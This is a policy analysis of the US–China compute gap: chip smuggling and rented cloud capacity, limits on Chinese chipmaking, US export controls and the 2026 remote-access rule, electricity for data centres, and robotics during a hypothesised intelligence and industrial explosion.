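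Most of the other rented chips are in Asia. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a $1.2 billion deal in which China's Tencent got access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips through a Japanese cloud provider. Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's new capacity in contracts of five to seven years. According to Rogelberg, Carnegie thinks Chinese customers prefer third countries because Washington can collect intelligence more easily inside US borders. Some rented chips may do little for AI research. For example, ByteDance still owns 19.9% of TikTok's American business and may need American data centres to serve it.

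### What limits Chinese chipmaking

The Institute for Progress (IFP) expected Huawei to make 62,000–160,000 B300-equivalents in 2026, compared with 6.89 million for American companies, whose chips are mostly made in Taiwan. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) puts China's output at 1–2% of the American figure in 2026, down from 1–4% in 2025.

The first limit is lithography. Chinese fabs can't buy EUV machines, so SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, uses older machines whose light has a longer wavelength. To print a very fine pattern with them, SMIC has to split it across several exposures. Each extra exposure takes machine time and adds a chance of error.

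Blablová and Rahman report that SMIC's yield, the share of chips that come out usable, was below 50% for the 7-nanometre generation, compared with 90% at TSMC. Huawei's best chip at the time, the Ascend 910C, did only a third as much arithmetic as Nvidia's B200. If those yields applied to these two chips, TSMC would get more than five times as much compute as SMIC from every 100 chips attempted. This comparison is only rough, because TSMC makes the B200 on a newer process that has its own yield.

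Memory is the second limit. An AI chip needs both a processor and high-bandwidth memory, and IFP describes China's capacity for each as extremely limited. If SMIC doubled its processor output, Huawei would still need more memory to finish more chips. US controls now cover this memory too.

Huawei's past output also makes China look more self-sufficient than it was. Blablová and Rahman cite an estimate that TSMC made more than two million Ascend 910B processors that reached Huawei through shell companies after the controls began. TSMC says it complied with the law. If all two million worked and went into finished chips, they would amount to about 760,000 H100-equivalents, more than Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling. TSMC has stopped those shipments, so SMIC has to replace them before it can increase the total supply.

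Poor software makes Chinese chips less useful for training than their specifications suggest. Developers describe Huawei's programming tools as unstable and badly documented, while Nvidia has been refining its own since 2007. Using public data, the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, found that developers had used Chinese chips to train only two of 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025 (CNAS, 2025). ByteDance and Tencent said they planned to run finished models on Huawei chips and keep their Nvidia chips for training. In a software explosion, this split would help China more than it does now, because the chips that run finished models would also run the AI systems doing the research.

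Chinese chip production is growing quickly. IFP cites a SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC would make 2.75 times as many processors for Huawei in the last quarter of 2026 as in the first. But American production is growing too. If Chinese output tripled every year and American output grew 2.5-fold, China's output would rise from 1–2% of America's to 2–4% in four years. Huawei's roadmap has no chip to match Nvidia's 2024 H200 until the end of 2027 at the earliest.

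A Chinese EUV machine would remove the most important limit, but a working prototype would not be enough for large-scale production. Dylan Patel estimates that making a gigawatt of Nvidia's newest chips each year takes about 3.5 of ASML's EUV machines, each running at 75 wafers an hour. If the first Chinese model ran at a tenth of that speed, SMIC would need about 35 of them for the same output. It would also need a manufacturing process that uses them and enough memory for the finished chips. Even a successful machine would therefore probably add little to China's compute before the end of the decade.

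### Export controls since 2022

US controls on Chinese technology began with particular companies, such as Huawei in 2019. On October 7, 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security extended them to advanced chips in general and the equipment used to make them. A year later, the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) widened the rules and tightened the performance limits. In December 2024, the bureau added more chipmaking equipment and, as the law firm Squire Patton Boggs explains, high-bandwidth memory.

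In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system. The Trump administration restricted the H20 in April, announced in May that it would not enforce the Biden rule, and reversed the H20 restriction in July. China then discouraged its companies from buying the chip, and sales did not resume.

**The H200 rule**, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), took effect on January 15, 2026. It replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips up to about the level of the H200. The seller has to certify that American customers won't face delays and that production for China won't take factory capacity from chips for the US. An independent American laboratory has to test samples from each shipment. Sales of a chip to China can't exceed half of what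 the seller has shipped to American customers, so a chip made only for China would not qualify.

This rule gave China access to a chip that is a generation old but still good enough for frontier work. IFP calculated that Chinese developers could use H200s to build training clusters as powerful as American ones for about 50% more money. Without any exports or smuggling, it expected the US to get 21–49 times as much of the compute produced in 2026 as China. With unlimited H200 sales, that advantage would fall to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. The ranges are wide because they depend on how much China would buy and on whether American companies could use fast, low-precision arithmetic that the H200 lacks.

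Actual sales of about 40,000 chips are far below those scenarios. IFP had expected Chinese companies to want large numbers of H200s because China had nothing comparable. The certification rules may have deterred buyers, or Beijing may have discouraged them, as it did with the H20. So far, permitted sales have given China much less compute than smuggling and renting have.

The H200 rule also left a gap for rentals. A Chinese company that wanted to buy the chips for its own data centre in Malaysia still faced a presumption of denial, but it could rent better chips from a foreign owner there. In August, Stanciuc reported that US officials had begun mapping these rentals after the release of Kimi K3.

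The remote-access rule took effect on November 19, 2026. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the text, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Companies anywhere in the world need a licence to supply advanced US chips if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides significant compute to Chinese companies. The requirement also applies when a data centre takes on such customers later.

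The threshold for "significant" is low. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives it as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is around 760 H100s, which would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations at 40% of peak speed. The rule counts data centres that operate as a unified whole together, which makes it hard to assemble a large training run from several small sites. Running finished models is easier to divide among separate sites, so the threshold restricts training more tightly than deployment.

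The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of smuggling. American-owned companies are exempt from this part if they report their shipments. A third part makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use advanced foreign fabs.

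The rule does not cover data centres in the US, so ByteDance can keep renting there and others could follow. It exempts systems that recommend products or videos, but the same chips can train language models, and outsiders may struggle to tell how they are being used. Officials will review applications case by case, so the rule's effect depends on how many licences they grant. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. If they continue without one, the stated penalty is future export restrictions, which would stop them from getting new chips but leave the old ones running.

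Companies reacted before the deadline. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, that banks paused related loans, and that some data centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). It is not yet known how strictly officials will apply the rule.

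### Two futures for the compute gap

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, estimates the effects of looser and stricter policies. In both scenarios, it measures the compute gap by comparing chips located in the US with all the compute available to Chinese companies, including rented compute.

In the first scenario, President Trump makes deals with China and lets Chinese companies rent American compute through the big US cloud providers. The gap peaks at 7 in 2027 and then falls. In the second, the administration and Congress enforce the rules on smuggling and remote access and withdraw the H200 licences. The gap rises from 6 to 12 in 2027. After that, the gap depends heavily on Chinese chipmaking, as the figures for 2030 show.

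| US policy | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 17 | 5 |

The jump to 12 looks plausible given Grunewald's estimate. If almost half of China's compute is smuggled or rented, removing that share would nearly double the gap. Strict enforcement could not have this effect immediately, because smuggled chips already in China would keep running. But the American stock is growing so fast that the gap would also widen if China's stock stopped growing.

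Under strict enforcement, China would have 6% as much compute as the US in 2030 if its chipmaking grew slowly and 20% if it grew fast. Under the transactional approach, those figures would be 20% and 33%. If the American stock is the same in every case, fast growth in Chinese chipmaking and the looser US policy would each add 13 or 14 percentage points, so progress at SMIC and its suppliers would matter about as much as US policy.

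To reach 20% of American compute mainly with its own chips, China would need to raise its output from IFP's figure of 2% of American production to about 20% within about four years. Its annual growth factor would have to be about 1.8 times America's. If American output kept growing 2.5-fold a year, Chinese output would have to grow about 4.4-fold a year. If a shortage of EUV machines slowed American growth to 1.25-fold, the rate that Europe 2031 projects for the world's compute by 2031, Chinese output would have to grow about 2.2-fold. The shortage would not slow Chinese fabs, which work without those machines.

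Rhodium thinks a muddle between the two scenarios is more likely than either one, because fear of Chinese retaliation and changing influence in the White House would keep the US from committing. It also argues that both approaches require an end to smuggling and unregulated renting of chips. The US can't sell access on its own terms while Chinese companies can get the same chips elsewhere.

### The case for tighter controls and the case against

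Anthropic and other supporters of tight controls focus on the next few years. As Rhodium describes their case, the US has limited time to use its compute lead before full recursive self-improvement, and a delay in tightening controls could waste that time. They also argue that the US can risk deliberately slowing its own frontier research, known as pacing, only if China slows down too. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this policy because it competes with cheaper Chinese models and needs the kind of chips that Nvidia might otherwise sell to China.

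Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and other opponents of tighter controls expect AI that improves AI to be another step in ordinary development. They argue that tighter controls would push China to become self-reliant sooner and would cost the US the influence it has while China depends on American compute. Nvidia's financial interest is even more direct, since its H20 chip alone brought in almost $18 billion from China.

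Some evidence supports the claim about self-reliance. Huang said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen to 50% by May 2025. Blablová and Rahman put it at 90% before the controls. Chinese companies that can't buy from Nvidia have to buy from Huawei, which then uses the revenue to develop better chips. Hale (2026), in *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'*, reports on research that found Chinese companies had benefited from the restrictions.

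China was pursuing self-reliance in chips regardless of US export controls. Its 2017 AI plan identified hardware as a weakness, five years before the first broad chip controls. When the US allowed sales of the H20 to China again, Beijing discouraged companies from buying it. IFP points out that Chinese fabs can't make enough chips to meet demand, so an imported chip would add to China's compute and take few sales from Huawei. This argument is strong for the next few years, while equipment and memory limit Chinese production more than demand does. It is weaker over a decade, because guaranteed customers could finance Chinese equipment makers long enough to overcome those limits.

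The argument about influence works better for rented chips than for sold ones, because the owner of a data centre can stop serving a customer, but nobody can recall a chip once it is in China. According to Rogelberg, Huang told a Senate committee in December that there is "largely no difference" between using chips remotely and possessing them, which may be true for the engineer who trains a model. In Rhodium's scenarios, the gap might widen from 5 towards 17 if the US government allowed renting and then suddenly ended it while Chinese chipmaking was still weak. To benefit, the government would have to recognise the right moment and act before Chinese companies had trained the models they wanted. Those companies would also keep everything they had learned on the rented chips.

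Whether past controls have worked depends on their purpose. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, argues that the controls are about AI and the computing power it needs, rather than semiconductors for their own sake. By that standard, the controls could succeed even if China built a flourishing chip industry, as long as its total compute stayed far behind. The present gap in compute isn't entirely due to the controls, because American companies also spend far more on data centres. Chip smuggling and rented compute have probably restored much of what the controls took away.

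Much of the disagreement is about timing. Suppose Nvidia's side is right that strict controls would make Chinese chipmaking grow fast, while a looser, transactional policy would keep it slow. In Rhodium's table, the gap in 2030 is then 5 to 1 under both policies, but the gap in 2027 is 12 to 1 under strict controls and 7 to 1 under the looser policy. With Parrack's exponent of about 0.5, applied to national totals for simplicity, American research in 2027 would be about 3.6 times as fast as Chinese research under strict controls and 2.7 times as fast under the looser policy. Someone who expects full recursive self-improvement in 2027 or 2028 therefore has good reason to want strict controls, even if they make China more self-reliant later, while anyone expecting it in the late 2030s has more reason to worry about what Chinese fabs will be able to make by then.

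The expected date of an intelligence explosion also affects which controls matter most. Limits on remote access can reduce China's compute within months, and tighter controls on smuggling reduce the supply of new chips almost as quickly. Controls on chipmaking equipment have little effect on the chips China already has, but they would largely determine whether its own production could ever replace the compute it loses to the other controls.

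## Electricity and the building of data centres

Chips add to a country's compute only once they have a building, cooling and enough electricity to run. China is short of chips but has plenty of electricity, and some analysts expect a power shortage in the United States to reduce the American lead. Whether a shortage could do so depends on how much power AI needs, how quickly each country can supply it, and how much compute each country gets per unit of power.

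### From chips to gigawatts

SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, runs one of the world's largest AI data centres in Memphis, Tennessee. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, the company disclosed that a cluster of 110,000 Nvidia GB300 processors there uses 220 megawatts (MW) of server power, or 2 kilowatts (kW) per chip. The chip itself accounts for only part of this. Epoch AI calculates that servers of the previous generation used 1.53 times as much power as their AI chips, which would put a B300 at about 1.3 kW. Network switches and other computing equipment add 14% to the server power, and cooling, lighting and electrical losses add another 40% at peak. One million B300-equivalents would therefore need

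1,000,000 × 1.31 kW × 1.53 × 1.14 × 1.4 ≈ 3.2 million kW, or 3.2 gigawatts (GW)

A typical nuclear power plant produces about one gigawatt. Google and Amazon run their data centres more efficiently, and with the 20% overhead that Epoch AI assumes for them, the total falls to 2.7 GW.

The computing equipment for a million B300-equivalents needs about 2.3 GW, excluding cooling and other overhead. Analysts call this IT power and often use it to describe the size of a site. Epoch AI puts the capital cost at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, so a site of this size would cost about $87 billion, including $27 billion for land, buildings and utility works.

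The top five American developers have an average of 1.37 million B300-equivalents each, which would need about 4.4 GW if all the chips were B300s. They need more than that because older chips do less work per watt. Epoch AI estimates that running all the AI chips sold through 2025 would take about 30 GW. According to Epoch AI (2025), a load of that size is 5% of the average load on the US grid and 2.5% of the load on China's.

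### Two very different grids

China had 4,010 GW of generating capacity at the end of May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China's installed power generation capacity exceeds 4 billion kilowatts* (2026). Xinhua's *China's installed power generation capacity up 17.5 pct* (2025) reports growth of 17.5% in the year to September 2025, which means that China added about 550 GW in those twelve months. American developers plan to add 86 GW in 2026, which would be a national record, according to government figures in Live in the Future's *America Is Adding 86 Gigawatts of Power This Year* (2026).

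These totals could be misleading, because data centres run day and night and most of China's new capacity is solar and wind. The *Chinese PV Industry Brief* (2025) from pv magazine gives 253 GW of solar and 70 GW of wind for the first ten months of 2025. But China's thermal capacity, mostly coal, also grew 6% in a year to 1,510 GW, according to Mysteel. That increase of about 85 GW is as much as the US plans to add from all sources. China also has 36 nuclear reactors under construction, which the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) expects to supply 38.9 GW. Live in the Future counts only 7 GW of the new American capacity as able to run at night. This looks too strict, since wind farms and batteries can supply some power after dark, but the US is clearly adding far less steady power than China.

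Electricity use gives a better sense of scale than capacity. China used 10,368 terawatt-hours in 2025, 5% more than the year before, according to S&P Global's *China's 2025 power consumption tops 10 trillion kWh for first time* (2026). The increase alone equals about 56 GW of continuous power, enough to run more than 17 million B300s. The top five American developers together have about 6.9 million B300-equivalents.

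China's spare generating capacity is less certain, and on a still winter evening it would be much smaller than the country's reported reserve margin suggests. The energy analyst David Fishman told Fortune (2025) that China's reserve margin, its capacity beyond peak demand, has never fallen below 80–100%. American regional grids usually have about 15%. China's figure probably counts solar and wind farms at their full rating, though they often produce much less. Its thermal plants could supply only about 28% more than average demand, and peak demand is well above the average. Nuclear and hydroelectric plants would add to that supply, but not enough to match Fishman's figure.

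In the US, the main difficulty is getting electricity to the data centre. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* argues that the country has enough energy and that the constraint is connecting new data centres to the grid. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), found that new power sources took an average of five years to get a grid connection in 2023, up from less than two years between 2000 and 2007. The US built an average of 700 miles of new transmission lines a year from 2017 to 2021, down from 2,000 miles a year from 2012 to 2016.

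Equipment shortages add to the delay. Buyers in North America wait more than two years on average for a large transformer, which changes the voltage of electricity between long-distance lines and customers. The average was one year before the COVID-19 pandemic, and some buyers now wait five. The wait for a large gas turbine is two to three years or more, and GE Vernova, one of the main manufacturers, is sold out through 2028. China makes many of the critical parts for transformers itself.

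### Time to first operation

Despite these problems, American companies build AI data centres quickly. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large project takes about 24 months from approval to running its first chips in the US, 22 in the United Arab Emirates (not counting any delays from the war with Iran), 34 in the UK and 42 in Germany. These figures are judgements, based in most countries on a few projects, and they have only moderate-to-low confidence in those for countries outside the US.

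The American figure is the average of two others, 18 months for projects that generate their own power at first and 30 months for those that wait for the grid. Companies call on-site generation "behind the meter" because the electricity doesn't pass through the utility's meter. In Epoch AI's data on large American sites, the averages were shorter, at 13 and 25 months. Phillips-Robins and colleagues lengthened them because grid queues have grown and Epoch AI may have picked unusually fast projects.

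Their comparison leaves out China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images to follow a large campus in Inner Mongolia, where Huawei began clearing land in October 2023 and had its first building running 20 months later. In August 2026, after 34 months, the campus had 170 MW of IT power. SpaceXAI got the first cluster at Colossus 2 running in under eight months and had 946 MW after less than 16, though it started with an existing building. Huawei may have built slowly because it didn't have enough chips to fill the halls sooner. Still, the two sites give no sign that China's advantage in electricity has made it faster at building AI data centres.

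Phillips-Robins and colleagues also modelled the cost of delays, using the example of a 100 MW American data centre that is worth about $10 billion over its lifetime, opens in stages and replaces its chips every four years.

| Change | Loss of lifetime value |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | $550 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| State tax incentives end | $338 million |
| Three-month delay | $178 million |
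| 20% tariff on servers, with buyers paying 60% of it | $172 million |

In the model, electricity costs less than 5% of the data centre's annual revenue, while chips and servers cost far more. A company should therefore be willing to pay twice the usual price for electricity if this lets it open the site a year sooner.

The cost of a delay comes almost entirely from the discount rate. The model discounts future income by about 6% a year, and at that rate receiving $10 billion one year late costs $566 million, close to the model's result. This assumes that the company also buys its chips later. If it had already bought the chips and they sat unused, the loss would be much greater, because a full 100 MW site earns nearly $200 million a month and its chips soon become outdated. An AI developer would also lose a year of research, which could matter more than the money in an intelligence explosion.

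### A ceiling or a delay?

CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* calls electricity the "most acutely binding constraint" on American computing capacity. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Weakest Link* says that China can plan power stations and data centres together, so it might expand faster at short notice. In 2024, American data centres of all kinds used 184–231 terawatt-hours of electricity, more than the 140 used by Chinese ones, but China has a much larger electricity supply.

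Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, takes the opposing view that companies able to pay for high-value AI chips can probably pay for the power too. They can install gas turbines, as Musk's company did when it brought a 140 MW data centre online in 122 days. Solar power with batteries could supply more, although today's batteries run down after a few hours.

Flexible demand might add more still. Grids are built to meet a few hours of very high demand each year, so they have spare capacity the rest of the time. If data centres cut their annual electricity use by 0.25% by partly shutting down at those peaks, the US grid would have room for another 76 GW, according to Ostrovsky. That cut equals switching off completely for about 22 hours a year. Ostrovsky acknowledges that data centres would already do this if it were easy.

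Rhodium Group's *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers on US Energy* (2026) supports part of each view. In its higher-demand scenario, equipment shortages and slow approvals keep the US from adding much new generation by 2030. The US still meets demand, including from AI companies, by running its existing gas and coal plants more, which would raise emissions.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues find that on-site gas costs more than grid power in most markets and works best for sites of a few hundred megawatts. Operators need spare turbines or batteries in case a turbine fails, and most intend to switch to the grid eventually. A single power plant might also be too small for the biggest training runs. Ostrovsky notes that these could need 10 GW by the end of the decade, while the largest US plant has a capacity of about 7 GW. Developers could instead train one model across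 several data centres linked by fibre-optic cables.

Meeting demand for power may become harder around 2028. Ostrovsky expects US AI data centres to need up to 100 GW by 2030 if current trends continue, but a rough calculation suggests they could do so sooner. If the US has 72% of the world's AI compute, its share of the 30 GW at the end of 2025 was about 22 GW. New computing capacity has grown about 2.5-fold a year, and hardware has become about 1.4 times as efficient each year, so power use would grow about 1.8-fold a year. At that rate, the US would pass 100 GW around the middle of 2028. The extra 78 GW would use all the capacity that flexible demand could free.

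Shortages of memory and advanced processors will probably slow the growth in data centres' electricity demand, which would give utilities more time to meet it. Because a data centre needs both chips and power, an American company gains little from more chips or a faster grid connection if it is short of the other.

### What companies built in 2026

The build-out so far fits the view that obtaining power adds cost and delay. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the Indiana site that Amazon built for Anthropic first, with about 1,037 MW of IT power in November. Colossus 2 had 946 MW and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had 824 MW. Each estimate has about an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

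The record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown 2.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. The record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Developers can increase their compute faster than their electricity supply because better chips do about 1.4 times as much work per watt each year.

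Companies have achieved this speed partly by not waiting for grid connections. In May, Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, counted 59 gas turbines at the Mississippi site that powers SpaceXAI's data centres. Civil rights and environmental groups sued over missing permits and asked a court to shut the turbines down. The company replied that its data centres "cannot currently function" without them. At least one of the largest American sites therefore risks losing power through a court order as much as through a technical failure.

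More large sites are under construction. Epoch AI expects Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin to have about 2,263 MW of IT power in 2028, more than twice as much as any site has now. Developers have started work on all the sites in this ranking, though a planned building can remain unfinished or without electricity.

### Why electricity only partly makes up for weaker chips

Huawei's chips need much more electricity than Nvidia's for the same amount of compute. Dividing a site's IT power by its number of H100-equivalents gives the power needed per unit of compute, including the servers and networks that the chips need but not cooling.

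| Site | Main chips | IT power | H100-equivalents | Power per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | Nvidia B200 and B300 | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | 0.85 kW |
| Colossus 1 | Nvidia H100, H200 and B200 | 340 MW | 276,000 | 1.23 kW |
| Huawei Horinger | Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C | 170 MW | 81,000 | 2.10 kW |

Huawei's site uses about 2.5 times as much power per unit of compute as Colossus 2 and 1.7 times as much as Colossus 1. The figures for Colossus 1, the older Nvidia site, come from Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* reports a similar gap between complete systems, with Nvidia's delivering 2.3 times as much performance per watt as Huawei's.

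A building due to open at Horinger in early 2028 may need even more power per unit of compute. Epoch AI projects that it will use Huawei's newer Ascend 950 chips and add 37,000 H100-equivalents and 135 MW, or about 3.6 kW per H100-equivalent. This projection relies on reported plans and an assumed number of chips, so it could change considerably.

At Horinger's current efficiency, one million B300-equivalents would need about 5.3 GW of IT power, or 7.4 GW with 40% overhead. Matching the compute of the top five American developers would take about 50 GW, which is only 4% of China's average demand and less than the growth in its consumption in 2025. The extra cost would also be manageable. If electricity takes less than 5% of an American data centre's revenue, 2.5 times as much electricity at the same price would take less than 12.5%.

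China is short of chips rather than electricity. Even at the high end of the estimate for 2026, Huawei's output of 160,000 B300-equivalents would need only about 1.2 GW, around 0.2% of the generating capacity that China added in a year. At that rate of production, Huawei would take about 43 years to match the current compute of the top five American developers. Epoch AI identifies memory supply and performance per chip as Huawei's main constraints through 2028.

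Spare electricity is still useful to China because it lets Chinese companies run chips that would be too inefficient to use where power is scarce. It would also let them run imported chips without waiting for new power plants if American export controls loosened or failed. The same gigawatt would provide about 2.5 times as much compute with new Nvidia chips as with Huawei's.

### When new power would arrive too late

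A software explosion lasting only a few months would run almost entirely on sites that already had power. Even Colossus 2 took nearly eight months to start up, and a typical American site takes about three times as long. Companies could finish buildings that were almost ready, but a power station begun during the explosion would probably open too late. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, told Faster, Please! that large clusters of Nvidia's current Blackwell chips would probably be enough for another tenfold improvement in AI through automated research. If so, the data centres companies are building now might matter more than anything either country could build later.

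An AI-technology explosion would last longer, but it would not necessarily need much more electricity. If AI designed a chip that did ten times the work on the same power, a company could install these chips in an existing data centre and get ten times the compute without a new grid connection. Owners of large powered sites would have room for the new chips as soon as fabs delivered them. The US has far more such sites than China, and TSMC would be much better able than China's fabs to make an advanced new design.

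China's electricity would matter most in a full-stack explosion, which would add chips for years and need power for mines, factories and robots as well as data centres. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* gives China a serious chance of overtaking the US after 2030, because it might have its own EUV machines by then while the US runs into worse power shortages. The machines are essential because extra electricity can't produce compute without chips to use it. But if China solved its chip problem, the US would have to expand its grid much faster to keep up, which would require transformers whose critical parts often come from China.

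## Factories, robots and the industrial base

A full-stack explosion needs machines that can build more machines, including those that make chips and power stations. Davidson and Hadshar (2025) describe how this might happen in *The Industrial Explosion*. They expect it to start after the intelligence explosion and run more slowly. A company can copy a trained AI model onto millions of chips almost at once, but it would need years to build millions of robots.

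### From AI-directed workers to robot factories

In the first stage, AI directs human workers, who wear cameras and microphones. It watches what they do, tells them how to do it better and reorganises whole factories around what it learns. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold. They round this down from 12, the product of three factors: 2 from bringing ordinary workers close to the best ones, 3 from running every firm as well as the top firms, and 2 from office workers moving to manual jobs after AI takes over their own. The last factor looks too high for countries where most people already do manual work.

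In the second stage, robots replace the human workers. Many factories would make parts for machines that make parts for other machines, until the factories together could reproduce everything they contain. No single robot would have to copy itself. Humanoid robots would be useful at first because existing equipment is designed for people.

The third stage is nanotechnology, in which tiny machines build things from the smallest scale up. Small things, such as bacteria, can reproduce faster than large ones. This is the most speculative stage, but if very capable AI could develop nanotechnology without building up industry first, today's factories would matter much less.

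### How fast robots could double

Davidson and Hadshar estimate the first doubling time in two ways. In 2022, US manufacturers produced $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If all of that output had been new factories and machines, the stock would have doubled in

5.4 / 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years

They think that better management by AI could make this two to four times as fast, which gives a year or less.

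Davidson and Hadshar's other method is to estimate how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. A robot that works day and night, and is twice as productive as an average labourer on $40,000 a year, does $240,000 worth of work a year. At a price of $100,000, it pays for itself in five months. They lengthen this to one or two years because robots on this scale would need new factories, which are expensive to build quickly. They then shorten it to about a year or less, because AI would also do the engineering and management that robot makers now pay people for.

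The paper calls itself a rough research note and expresses less confidence than usual in its methods and conclusions. It also gives two different answers, "on the order of a year" in the main text and "a few years" at the end of the appendix. Over a decade, an economy that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold, while one that doubles every three years grows about tenfold.

A more detailed calculation supports the shorter figure. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) used US government tables of what 402 industries bought from each other in 2017, such as the ore, coal and electricity needed to make steel. It then calculated which mix of industries could reproduce itself fastest if robots and chips did all the work. With 2017 production methods, output would double roughly every year. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* puts the doubling time between nine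 months and 1.2 years, depending on how many hours a week the machines run, or between 1.2 and 2.2 years if people consume part of the output.

Both estimates assume that AI can already do all physical work. Vasco Grilo reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), Moorhouse's interview with Binder, and commented that Binder's analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is.

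Growth would speed up if robots became cheaper to make as factories made more of them. In the US economy as a whole, production has to double about three times before costs halve. Davidson and Hadshar have no reliable figures for robots, so they use a range of one to five doublings. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one is shorter, a thousandfold increase would take 5.8 years if costs halve every five doublings, 4.4 years if they halve every three, and 2 years if they halve with each doubling. Doubling times might eventually fall to days or weeks. But some factories or machines may get cheaper more slowly than robots, and Davidson and Hadshar warn that these could hold back everything else.

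### A larger base or a shorter doubling time

Suppose one country starts with three units of industry and doubles it every two years. Another starts with one unit but has better AI running its factories, so it doubles every year. The second country catches up when

3 × 2^(t/2) = 2^t

t = log₂3 / (1 − 1/2) ≈ 3.2 years

By then, each country has nine units. If both instead doubled every year, the first would stay three times as large unless the second had started about 19 months earlier.

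A large industrial base multiplies a country's output by a fixed amount, while better AI adds to its lead for as long as the AI advantage lasts. That may not be long, since Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average. If the larger country got the same AI after seven months, it would still have about 2.4 times as much industry as the smaller one, and the ratio would then stop falling.

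The larger country might also learn faster because it builds more. If it had three times as much manufacturing experience as the smaller country, kept what it learned to itself and halved its costs with every three doublings of experience, it would grow 1.44 times as fast as before. The smaller country would then need 5.7 years to catch up instead of 3.2.

### The industrial base today

China's industrial lead over the US is much larger in new robots than in the value of what its factories make.

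| Country | Share of world manufacturing, 2024 | Industrial robots installed, 2025 | Robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 27.7% | 354,000 | 166 |
| United States | 17.3% | 38,500 | 307 |
| Japan | 5.2% | 36,200 | 446 |
| Germany | 4.9% | under 25,000 | 449 |
| South Korea | 2.5% | 30,000 | 1,220 |

The manufacturing shares measure value added and come from Cargoson, a freight-software company. The figures for robot installations and robots per worker come from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry body, which published the installation figures in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*.

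China's manufacturing value added is 1.6 times America's. If industry doubled every year, the US could make up that difference by starting eight months earlier, which is close to its average lead in AI models. But China installs 9.2 times as many robots, and closing that gap would take a head start of more than three years. Value added in dollars understates how much China physically makes, because many goods are cheaper there. Robot installations measure how fast a country is automating, but leave out most of the machines it already has.

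The next table shows how long the US would take to catch up with China on each measure if better AI let US industry double faster than China's. These times are based on China's industry doubling every two years and the US keeping its AI advantage until it catches up.

| US doubling time | Starting gap of 1.6 (manufacturing value) | Starting gap of 9.2 (new robots) |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 4.1 years | 19 years |
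| 12 months | 1.4 years | 6.4 years |
| 6 months | 5 months | 2.1 years |

China's share of world manufacturing has stopped rising quickly. It was about 6% in the early 2000s, according to ITIF's *New Study Finds US Share of Global Manufacturing Fall to 11 Percent* (2025). Baldwin's *Is China Still the World's Sole Manufacturing Superpower After Covid?* finds that the share rose very fast until 2015 and more slowly after that. Since the Covid-19 pandemic, China's share has fallen by almost a percentage point, while American manufacturing has picked up slightly. Xinhua's *China drives over 30% of global manufacturing growth during 2021-2025* (2025) quotes China's industry minister as saying that the country contributed over 30% of global manufacturing growth in that period, which would do little to raise a share that was already close to 30%. ITIF cites a UN projection that the American share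 will fall to 11% by 2030. On Cargoson's figures, that would mean the US losing more than a third of its share in six years.

Chinese installations of industrial robots rose 20% in 2025. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reports that Chinese makers of metal products and machinery installed 78,700 robots that year, which is more than all industries in the US and Japan combined. Metal products and machinery are among the first industries that an industrial explosion would need to expand. China also makes more than half of the world's steel.

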